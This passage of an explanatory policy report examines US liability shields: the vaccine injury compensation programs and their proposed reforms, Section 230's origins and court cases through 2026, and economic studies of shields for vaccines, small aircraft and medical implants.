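The 50 percent figure for the 1986 program understates a claimant's chances today. More than 5,000 families filed petitions claiming that vaccines had caused autism, mostly in the early 2000s. Special masters rejected the theory in test cases in 2009 and 2010, and thousands of dismissals followed. Of the decided petitions filed from 2006 through 2024, 74 percent led to payment.

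These payments are a poor measure of how many people vaccines injure. About 59 percent of the successful petitions filed since 2006 ended in settlements, in which the government did not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. Payments are rare even with settlements included. HRSA puts the rate at about one person for every million doses distributed, though its figures of 11,050 payments and 5.65 billion doses work out to nearly two per million.

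The countermeasures program's 2 percent success rate is partly the result of late and incomplete claims. The program received only 491 claims in its first decade, according to ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*, and the pandemic brought more than 13,000. By June 2026, it had denied 7,298 COVID-19 claims, about three-quarters of them because the applicant missed the deadline or did not send medical records. Of the roughly 1,570 claims it decided on the medical evidence, 7 percent succeeded, still a small fraction of the 1986 program's success rate. But the short deadline and the paperwork stop far more people than the standard of proof does, and the program does not pay for a lawyer to help applicants file on time or gather their records.

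People whose claims succeed may receive very little. A table of payments from HRSA (2025) includes $182.20 for a shoulder injury and $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, both after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. But families of people who died can receive more than they would under the 1986 Act. The newsletter post *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (2026) reports a payment of $370,376, an amount based on the federal benefit for public safety officers killed on duty.

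### Has the reason lapsed?

Critics of the shield point out that vaccine makers are now some of the largest drug companies in the world. In 2024, Merck sold $8.6 billion of Gardasil, and Pfizer sold $6.4 billion of its pneumococcal vaccines. The 1986 program spent $203 million that fiscal year, including lawyers' fees. That was less than 1.5 percent of the worldwide sales of those two product lines, and under 70 cents for each of the roughly 300 million vaccine doses distributed in the United States each year.

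So makers could clearly afford what the program pays. It is harder to say whether they could afford ordinary lawsuits, because juries can award much more than special masters and a mistaken theory about what vaccines cause can lead to thousands of claims at once. If 5,000 autism claims had each won $1 million, the $5 billion total would have matched everything petitioners have received since 1988. Courts might have rejected those claims too, but perhaps only after years of expensive trials with inconsistent results.

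Defenders also argue that vaccines earn thin margins, so a company facing large claims would rather stop selling a vaccine than defend it in court. This described DTP well in 1984 and may still fit some older vaccines, but it does not fit Gardasil. Supply also remains fragile because a few companies make most of the vaccines Americans use. Merck, for example, is the only company that sells a chickenpox vaccine in the United States. This lets it charge more, which supports the critics' argument, but if Merck stopped selling the vaccine, doctors would have no other chickenpox vaccine to give.

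Another defense of the system is that it also protects people who don't buy the vaccine. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect classmates, but parents deciding whether to pay for a shot may ignore that benefit. If lawsuits raise the price, as they did in 1986, fewer children get vaccinated and others fall ill. This argument is weaker today because the government pays for about half of children's vaccines and most insurance plans must cover recommended ones without charging the patient. Taxpayers and policyholders would therefore bear most of a price increase. But if a maker left the market, that would still hurt people who don't buy the vaccine.

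The best argument for a special system is that even a well-made vaccine will injure a few people. Making a company pay for injuries that no amount of care could prevent does not make the vaccine safer. It only spreads the cost, which a tax can do with less spent on lawyers. Compensation is also fair when states require the shots partly to protect others. But this reasoning covers only unavoidable injuries, so it supports the fund and a bar on suits over those injuries much more than a bar on claims that the maker passed up a safer design.

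Britain provides some evidence that vaccine makers can manage without the American system. It pays £120,000 to people severely disabled by certain vaccines and still lets them sue, and companies still supply vaccines there. But British courts are less generous to plaintiffs and rarely use juries in injury cases, so this shows only that makers will keep supplying vaccines under a milder form of liability. During the pandemic, European governments also agreed to indemnify COVID-19 vaccine makers against some claims. Much as in 1976, the fear was of unlimited claims over a new vaccine given quickly to a very large number of people.

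### Changing the shield without Congress

Much of the 1986 system depends on decisions by the health secretary, who since February 2025 has been Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. The secretary can change the injury table by regulation. Earlier administrations disagreed over whether to include shoulder injuries caused by the way a shot is given. The department added them in 2017, issued a rule to remove them in January 2021, and later rescinded that rule.

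The Congressional Research Service noted in May 2026 that some news reports had speculated about Kennedy adding autism or encephalopathy, a general term for brain disease, to the table. Claimants who met the table's requirements would then no longer have to prove that a vaccine caused the condition. The Act also gives people newly helped by a change to the table two years from the change to file, even for injuries that happened up to eight years before it. The fund, not the manufacturers, would pay these awards, but enough of them could exhaust it. Opponents could challenge such a change in court.

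Kennedy has also changed the institutions connected to the vaccine injury table. In January 2026, two members of the commission that advises on vaccine compensation learned by email that the department had removed them before their terms ended, according to *Members removed from federal vaccine injury advisory group* (2026). In October, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) described a department initiative that includes a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. More reports could prompt research that the department might later cite in revising the table, though the reports alone would not prove that vaccines cause more injuries.

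The recommended childhood schedule also affects liability. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the secretary must add a vaccine to the program once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children, and that the vaccine must also be subject to the tax. The Act has much less detail on what happens when the CDC withdraws a recommendation. This mattered in 2026, when the department cut back the vaccines it recommended for all children. A judge blocked the change, and PBS News' *The Trump administration just updated rules for CDC's vaccine advisory panel* (2026) reported in April that the ruling had also halted meetings of the panel behind the recommendations, at least temporarily. If a vaccine were removed from the program, injured people would lose access to the fund, and its maker could face ordinary lawsuits again.

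### Repeal or repair

Two bills would remove the shield. Representative Paul Gosar introduced one in July 2025, and Senator Rand Paul has introduced a companion. Gosar's bill would let people sue without first going to the compensation program and would remove the program's filing deadline, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2025). Nobody could collect from both a lawsuit and the program for the same injury. The Republican Liberty Caucus (2026), which supports the bill, says it would also take COVID-19 vaccines out of the PREP Act.

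Americans can choose between a lawsuit and the program, but only after filing with the program, and since *Bruesewitz* they cannot base the lawsuit on a vaccine's design. The caucus is therefore not quite right to describe this choice as a right they have lacked since 1986. If Congress repealed the filing requirement and the bar on design claims but kept the fund, people with strong evidence would probably go to court for larger awards, while those with weaker cases would use the fund. Makers would then face those lawsuits on top of the tax.

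A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would keep the system and pay claimants more. In *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation & Provide Relief* (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026), its sponsors, Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Lloyd Smucker, complain of long delays and outdated limits. Petitions rose 62 percent between fiscal years 2015 and 2025, but the law still allows only eight special masters to decide them. The bill would require at least ten and give claimants five years to file. It would also open the program to claims over COVID-19, RSV, shingles and dengue vaccines.

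The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026) would raise both $250,000 figures to $600,000 and the tax from 75 cents to $2.20. The tax would nearly triple, in line with prices since 1986, but the awards would increase only 2.4 times and remain worth less than they were then. The bill also does not index the awards to inflation, so they would immediately start losing value again.

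Lawyers for claimants support the bill. The law firm mctlaw says in *Congress Urged to Pass the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026) that the countermeasures program has denied more than 99 percent of the claims it has decided. Official figures for COVID-19 claims show 98.5 percent denied and fewer than 1 percent paid. One of the firm's lawyers advised on the bill's drafting, and moving these claims to the 1986 program would also benefit lawyers, since that program pays their fees.

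Industry has also backed the bill, at least through a coalition that includes vaccine makers. The Adult Vaccine Access Coalition's *AVAC Statement on the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026) praises the existing program for giving manufacturers more certainty and helping to keep supply stable, which is essentially the reason Congress gave in 1986.

The bill would let people injured by COVID-19 vaccines seek money from the better program, but vaccine makers would give up little because the bill expressly preserves the PREP Act's immunity. Someone who turned down an award and sued the manufacturer would still have to prove willful misconduct.

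## How did internet companies get a broad immunity, and why has it lasted?

Section 230, which Congress passed in February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, bars most lawsuits that would hold a website responsible for what its users post. Ten years earlier, Congress had shielded vaccine makers in exchange for a tax that pays for a compensation fund, but it required no tax, fund or insurance from internet companies. An injured person can still sue whoever wrote the post, but authors are often anonymous or have no money, and the victim then bears the loss. The law has no sunset or review clause.

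### A penalty for moderating

Under libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for what it prints, while a distributor such as a bookstore is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was selling something libelous. A federal court applied the distributor rule to an early online service in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). The law firm Simpson Thacher attributes the result to the fact that CompuServe exercised no editorial control over its forums.

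CompuServe's rival Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that scanned for offensive words, and volunteer "board leaders" who could delete posts. In 1994, an anonymous user wrote on a Prodigy bulletin board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage firm, had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued for $200 million. In May 1995, a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher. In his opinion, reproduced by Issues in Internet Law, he reasoned that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to more liability than CompuServe. He doubted that networks would stop moderating as a result, because he expected customers to pay extra for a moderated service.

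Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit that October, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Under the two decisions, a service that deleted some offensive posts could be liable for all the ones it missed, so it was safer to delete nothing.

### What Congress wrote

Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to reverse the Prodigy decision. Its main sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second provision protects services that in good faith remove material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

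A defendant relying on the main sentence of Section 230 has to show that it provides or uses an online service, that the lawsuit treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the content. A company fails the last condition if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content, which is why lawyers disagree about whether the immunity covers what an AI system writes.

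Section 230 is an immunity rather than a safe harbor. Its main sentence gives a site that never deletes anything the same protection as one that polices itself, even though the heading above both provisions refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking, which suggests a reward for doing so. The only duty Section 230 imposes, added in 1998, is to tell customers that parental-control products are available. It does not change federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law.

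Congress listed several purposes for the law, including promoting the internet's "continued development", keeping its market free of regulation, and removing disincentives for software that lets parents block material. The first sounds like the infant-industry argument, but Congress also found that online services had already flourished with little regulation. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, later denied that they had been protecting an infant industry. In comments to the Federal Communications Commission in 2020, they argued that they had been responding to the volume of user posts, a problem that grows with the internet.

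### Zeran's telephone

Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with slogans that joked about the attack, and told readers to call Kenneth Zeran at his home in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement. He received death threats, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran sued, arguing that AOL had deleted the posts too slowly, refused to publish a retraction and failed to screen for new posts.

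Zeran accepted that AOL was no longer liable as a publisher, but he argued that Section 230 had left distributor liability alone. Under that rule, a bookstore that keeps selling a book after learning that it is libelous can be liable. Wilkinson (1997), writing for a federal appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online*, rejected this argument. He reasoned that libel law treats a distributor who knowingly passes on a libel as one kind of publisher, so the immunity covered both. He also relied on Congress's aim of protecting free speech online, according to the First Amendment encyclopedia published by Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU).

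Wilkinson's practical argument is the stronger part of the opinion. If notice created liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint and make a quick legal judgment about it. If a post earns the service a few cents and one complaint in a thousand leads to a $50,000 lawsuit, keeping the post after a complaint costs $50 on average, so the service will delete it without checking whether the complaint is true. Anyone could then silence a critic by complaining. A service that looked for bad posts would also find more of them and so become liable for more, which is the problem Congress had set out to solve.

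The opposing reading begins with the word "publisher". Lawyers had long distinguished publishers from distributors, and the Prodigy ruling depended on that distinction. If Congress only wanted to reverse that ruling, it could have treated Prodigy like CompuServe, which would have left Zeran with a claim. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* also calls it ironic that Wilkinson drew a broad protection for speech from a provision meant to encourage screening. And his rule removes the legal incentive to act from the company that can most easily stop the harm. AOL could delete the posts in minutes, while Zeran couldn't delete them or find out who had written them.

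The text permits either reading. Wilkinson's rule makes more sense as policy for a disputed restaurant review, where AOL could not have known who was right, than for a prank that AOL could have exposed with one phone call.

Carome, Jain and Coleman (2010), one of whom had represented AOL in the case, reported that courts across the country had consistently followed his reading. In 2018, the California Supreme Court held that Yelp did not have to remove a review that a lower court had found defamatory. Courts also applied the reading well beyond libel. In 2008, an appeals court dismissed a negligence suit against MySpace by the family of a girl who was sexually assaulted by a man she had met through the site. In 2019, Matthew Herrick lost a suit against the dating app Grindr, to which he had repeatedly complained about fake profiles. A former boyfriend had used them to send more than a thousand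 men to Herrick's home and workplace.

The immunity had some limits. Also in 2008, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that a roommate-matching site could be liable for a questionnaire it had written itself, which made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children.

### Two rules that depend on notice

Congress chose a different rule for copyright in 1998, a year after *Zeran*. Section 230 did not cover copyright claims, and record companies and film studios had the influence to insist on a narrower shield. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that hosts users' files is protected from damages only if it promptly removes infringing material it knows about, including after a proper notice from the copyright owner. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A user who thinks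 the notice is mistaken can object, and the site then generally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

The European Union adopted a similar rule for all kinds of illegal content in 2000. A host is not liable for material it stores if it does not know the material is illegal and acts quickly when it finds out. Governments may not require it to monitor everything. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept this rule and added that a host does not lose protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, which directly addresses the Prodigy problem.

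| | Section 230 | US copyright safe harbor | EU hosting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Most civil claims over users' content | Copyright only | Any illegal content |
| Effect of a valid notice | None | The host must remove the material or risk liability | The host must act if the notice makes the illegality clear |
| Protection for voluntary moderation | Yes | Yes, if the host meets the other conditions | Yes |
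| Built-in review | None | None | Commission evaluation by November 2027, then every five years |

Wilkinson's prediction about over-removal has some support from copyright. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a sample of automated notices, most of them sent to Google's search engine, and found that nearly a third were of questionable validity. But large hosting businesses could develop without his rule. YouTube grew under the copyright safe harbor, although copyright was probably the largest legal risk for a site that hosted other people's videos.

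In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice limited the hosting rule in a case much like Zeran's. An anonymous user of a Romanian marketplace had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The court held that the hosting rule did not excuse the marketplace from its duties under data protection law.

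### The sex-trafficking exception

Congress first cut Section 230 back substantially in 2018. Three young women had sued the classified-advertising site Backpage, saying traffickers had sold them through it when they were minors, and a federal appeals court had dismissed their suit. Congress responded with a law, usually known as FOSTA, which declared that Section 230 was never meant to protect websites that "unlawfully promote and facilitate prostitution". The law allows victims' civil suits and state prosecutions when the underlying conduct violates the federal sex-trafficking statute. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

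Websites reacted at once. Craigslist closed its personal ads in March 2018, before the president had signed the bill. Prosecutors seized Backpage under older statutes five days before the law took effect, and GAO found in 2021 that they had used the law's new criminal charge only once. No victim had yet won damages under the section that created the charge. GAO also reported that some sites had moved abroad, making it harder for investigators to get evidence.

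*Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) surveyed sex workers, many of whom said that losing these sites had reduced their income and made it harder to screen clients. The sample was small and not random, so the survey can't establish how common these effects were, but its findings are consistent with what the websites did.

Courts have also read the exception for civil suits narrowly. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held in a case against Reddit that victims must show that the website's own conduct, not just its users' conduct, violated the trafficking statute. Another appeals court upheld FOSTA against a free-speech challenge in 2023, and the law remains in force.

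### Does recommending a post count as publishing it?

Early bulletin boards mostly listed posts in order. Later platforms chose posts for each user, and plaintiffs began to argue that this choice was the company's own act. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, sued Google because YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. In May 2023, the Supreme Court declined to decide in *Gonzalez v. Google* whether Section 230 protected such recommendations. On the same day, it ruled in a related case that hosting and recommending such material did not amount to aiding terrorism, so the family probably had no claim even without the immunity.

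*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) narrowed the immunity further. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of it in her feed. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims over that recommendation. The Supreme Court had recently suggested that platforms exercise their own free-speech rights when they compile a feed. The appeals court reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own speech, it is not information provided by somebody else.

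Other appeals courts disagree. The Second Circuit ruled in 2019 that the immunity covered Facebook's recommendations, and the Fourth Circuit reached a similar result in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in October 2025. Whether a family can sue over a recommendation therefore depends partly on where it files.

### The design cases of 2026

Plaintiffs have had more success suing over how a platform works. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. The claim did not depend on any message the boys had sent. In thousands of later suits, plaintiffs make a similar argument about features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which they say keep children on social media and harm their mental health.

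A California state judge rejected the companies' Section 230 defense in November 2025 and sent three of these cases to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). TikTok and Snap settled before the first trial. In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owes $2.1 million (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

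One day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury found the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to such a claim because the misleading statements were Meta's own.

Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April that Section 230 immunity did not bar the state's suit over Instagram. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the court reasoned that the alleged harm came from the platform's design rather than the content it published. In May, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop a similar suit by Vermont (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Meta's appeal in Vermont social media addiction case*), but that refusal did not decide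 any question about Section 230.

The distinction between design and content is hard to apply. Meta argues that complaints about features are really complaints about publishing decisions, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that defends Section 230. The argument has some force, since autoplay would bother nobody if there were nothing to watch. One test is whether the harm would remain if every video were innocuous. A child who scrolls through cooking clips until four in the morning still loses sleep, but Nylah Anderson would not have died from watching them.

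In August, the Ninth Circuit considered the same defense in more than 3,000 federal suits. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 covered some features and not others, and the companies wanted to appeal immediately. Defendants normally have to wait until a case ends to appeal, unless the law gives them immunity from being sued at all. The court held that Section 230 gives only a defense against liability, so the appeal came too early. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether the features were protected.

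In *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon treat this as far more than a procedural ruling. They argue that the law's main value lies in ending weak cases before the legal bills mount, and that courts have been eroding that protection for several years. A defendant can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case at the outset, but if the judge wrongly refuses, the company may now have to pay for a whole trial before an appeals court can correct the mistake.

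Sixteen days after that decision, and eight days into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle the states' claims. It will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. By default, users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). About 30 percent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying a matching sum, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Even the full amount averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

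The judge has since approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Like the *Dali* settlement, it sets no precedent on the shield. It also does not end the suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The appeal in the Los Angeles case may give a higher court its first chance to rule on these design claims after a full trial.

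### Bills with an end date

Members of both parties want Congress to end the immunity on a fixed date. The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), introduced by five Republicans and five Democrats, would repeal it two years after enactment. In the House, Harriet Hageman's bill would end it on December 31, 2026, and the *PROTECT Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would simply repeal it. None had become law by early December 2026, and all three will expire when this Congress ends in January. In November, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators hoped to use the annual defense bill to pass online safety measures.

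The sponsors want nearly opposite things from the companies. *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office, concentrates on children whom platforms fail to protect, which implies that companies remove too little. *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), from Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office, criticizes them for removing too much. She wants to replace "otherwise objectionable" with "unlawful" in one provision of Section 230, so that companies would lose that provision's protection when they delete lawful posts they dislike.

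This disagreement helps explain why the law has lasted. Congress passed FOSTA by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate because nearly everyone agreed on the harm. No such majority supports a general replacement, so the immunity continues. Hageman argues that only a deadline would force Congress to debate reform, and she calls it "legislative malpractice" to grant broad powers without a sunset clause. But Congress might extend the deadline, as it did with nuclear power.

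### Large platforms and small forums

Section 230 is no longer needed to help the internet develop, if that was its purpose, because the largest platforms can pay for moderators, lawyers and damages. A resolution before the California State Assembly supports the two-year sunset and quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that platforms "enjoy greater protections from suit than nearly any other industry". Thomas objects that platforms claim constitutional rights by calling a feed their own speech, but say it is other people's speech when they are sued.

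Congress intended that combination for moderation. Cox and Wyden wanted a service to be able to delete some posts without becoming liable for the rest, and a company with three billion users needs that protection as much as Prodigy did. Thomas's complaint is stronger for recommendations, where a company chooses which video to push to a particular child.

Defenders also point out that most of those protected are not large companies. EFF's *Section 230* (2025) mentions email, Yelp, Etsy and Reddit, and the statute also covers users, such as people who forward someone else's message. The First Amendment would defeat many lawsuits against them anyway, but often later and at greater cost. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, has estimated that getting a case dismissed at the outset costs up to $80,000, while defending it through the exchange of evidence can cost more than $500,000. The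 operator of a neighborhood forum might close it rather than risk either expense. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, told Congress in 2021 that large platforms should get immunity only if they have systems to remove unlawful content, a condition that Meta could meet more easily than a new competitor.

The original reason for protecting moderation still holds, but it does not justify all the immunity that courts have based on it. A host can be free to moderate without being entitled to ignore posts it knows are unlawful. Europe's experience suggests that hosts can operate under a duty to act on such posts, though an American version would probably be harsher, because American juries can award much larger damages and the losing side usually does not pay the winner's legal costs. Requiring removal only after a court has found a post unlawful would avoid most mistaken deletions and would have changed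 the result in the Yelp case, but it would have done little for Zeran, who needed the calls to stop that week.

Congress could also keep the full immunity for small sites and impose a duty to act on notice only on large ones. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Exempting small sites would protect them, but most people post on large platforms, which might still delete their lawful speech to avoid liability.

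## Do liability shields make industries grow, and at what cost to safety?

Nobody knows how large American internet companies would have become without Section 230, because Congress protected all of them at once. Economists have learned more about vaccines, small aircraft and medical devices, where a change in liability affected some products but not similar ones. Their studies show that lawsuits can raise prices and drive suppliers away, but that the threat of one sometimes encourages research.

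### Vaccine prices

In the 1980s, American doctors could give children the DTP vaccine or DT, a version without the pertussis part. The two cost almost the same to make, but most of the lawsuits were over the pertussis part. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning 1994) therefore treats the gap between their prices as the cost of liability. In 1975, the price of a dose was 73 cents for DTP and 71 cents for DT. By 1986, the gap was $14.04, about 96 percent of the price of DTP.

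That figure probably overstates what lawsuits cost. Manufacturers had been leaving the market, so scarcity may explain part of the increase. Lederle's own charge for liability was lower. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the company halved that charge to $2.62 a dose in January 1988, which implies about $5.24 the year before.

Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, continued the comparison after the no-fault compensation fund opened in 1988. The price of DTP, including the new tax, fell from $21.26 in 1987 to $7.73 in 1995, while the price of DT rose slightly. This is good evidence that the shield lowered the price of the vaccine that had drawn the lawsuits. They also report finding no evidence that vaccines became less safe, but they present no injury data.

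The shield did not make every vaccine cheaper. Merck's measles, mumps and rubella vaccine rose from $15.15 a dose in 1986 to $24.11 a few years later, according to Pink Sheet. A Merck lawyer said the company had never added a specific charge for liability, so it had none to remove.

High prices also affected children's health. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985, the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunized with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million. In this case, greater liability probably made children less safe.

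### Vaccine research

A shield could also encourage companies to develop new vaccines. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three policies that made certain vaccines more profitable: the 1986 law that created the compensation fund, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu shots. It compared new clinical trials for the affected vaccines with trials for 26 other diseases from 1983 to 1999. The policies were associated with about 1.2 extra trials a year for each affected vaccine, which had averaged 0.5 before. After seven years, regulators were also approving more of these vaccines.

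Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or animal testing. She suggests that companies already had workable vaccines and started human trials of them once the likely profit rose.

Her main result measures the combined effect of a liability shield and two policies that increased demand, so it can't isolate the shield's effect. Her counts for each vaccine are more informative.

| Vaccine | Policy | New trials per year, 1983–1986 | New trials per year, 1996–1999 |
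|---|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | Compensation fund | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | Compensation fund | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio | Compensation fund | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Compensation fund | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hepatitis B | Recommendation for infants | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Flu | Medicare coverage | 0 | 3 |
| Average of 26 other diseases | None | 0.09 | 0.6 |

Two of the four shielded vaccines gained fewer trials than the average unaffected disease. Trials of the other two, pertussis and diphtheria-tetanus, rose sharply, but companies often combine these vaccines in one shot. Finkelstein generally counted a trial of a combined shot once for each vaccine in it, so the two increases may partly reflect the same trials. She also judged that most of the research the fund prompted was probably wasteful, because three of the four vaccines were already very good. The waste was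 small, about $20 million a year for each vaccine.

Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*, estimated the shield's effect separately, using data from 1980 to 1995. Production of the four shielded vaccines rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to other vaccines, with no statistically significant change in prices or trials. Medicare coverage raised production by as much as 20 million doses and added about three trials a year. The comparison group includes separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which Philipson and colleagues list among the vaccines taxed for the fund. The shield probably covered these vaccines too, so the estimate of its effect could be too high or too low.

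Together, these studies suggest that the shield did more to keep existing vaccines available than to produce new ones, which is roughly what Congress wanted in 1986.

### Small aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most lawsuits against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane is 18 years old. A replacement part has its own 18-year period. Once the period ends, people hurt by a defect usually bear the loss themselves or rely on their own insurance.

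Congress gave this shield to an old industry in decline. Cessna and Piper had been building planes since 1927 and Beech since 1932. Annual sales of small aircraft had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers could face a lawsuit over any plane they had ever sold, and pilots were still flying thousands built in the 1930s and 1940s.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame lawsuits for the collapse in sales of new aircraft. They report that liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and cut those sales by 90 percent. As a result, some pilots kept flying older planes, which they estimate raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent from 1981 to 2000. Others bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability* (1993) was more cautious, listing liability as one of several possible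 causes of the decline, though the one people claimed mattered most.

After the act passed, lawsuits fell and production recovered. Cessna started making small planes again, and Piper returned to the market in 1995 after a bankruptcy. The timing suggests the shield helped, but the American economy was also growing strongly in those years.

It's also not obvious why the act would have increased production much. Cessna was liable for its old planes whether or not it built new ones. For a new plane, the act removed only claims at least 18 years away, and at 7 percent interest a dollar due in 18 years is worth about 30 cents today. The act may have helped the companies' finances and insurers more than it raised the expected profit on each new plane.

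The 18-year limit also made it possible to study safety. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold two decades ago, so if accidents become less common when the plane loses its liability coverage, the owner or pilot has probably become more careful. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, looked for this effect by comparing planes on either side of the limit, before and after 1994. ("Moral hazard" is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the harm.)

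They found that accidents became less common. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok, gives the published estimate as a 13.6 percent reduction in the probability of an accident. An earlier draft, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), used a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and put the reduction at about 11 percent. In that draft, the reduction was almost the same among planes that turned 18 after the act passed. When the two economists reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should have.

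Owners retired older planes sooner and flew much less at night. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok had to take the evidence on these precautions from accident records, which overrepresent careless pilots. To reduce this bias, they looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather.

The result has limits even for aviation. Some of the improvement came from people flying less, which is a loss to them. The draft's estimate that an 11 percent reduction would mean about 58 fewer deaths a year assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as others. But when Helland and Tabarrok separated accidents by severity, they found a decline only in minor ones.

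The study also can't show whether manufacturers took less care with planes they designed after 1994, because it holds the design fixed. Pilots also have unusual control over their own risk, whereas a baby receiving a vaccine can't respond to a liability shield by being more careful. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the act, while most victims of other shielded industries never asked to give up their claims.

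### Medical devices

In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Patients with silicone breast implants also sued companies that had supplied the silicone. Large suppliers then began refusing to sell materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

Selling plastic for implants was hardly worth the risk to a supplier. If it earned $100,000 a year from these sales and faced even a 1 percent annual chance of a $100 million judgment, its expected loss would be $1 million a year, ten times what it earned. It could stop selling to implant makers and keep its other customers.

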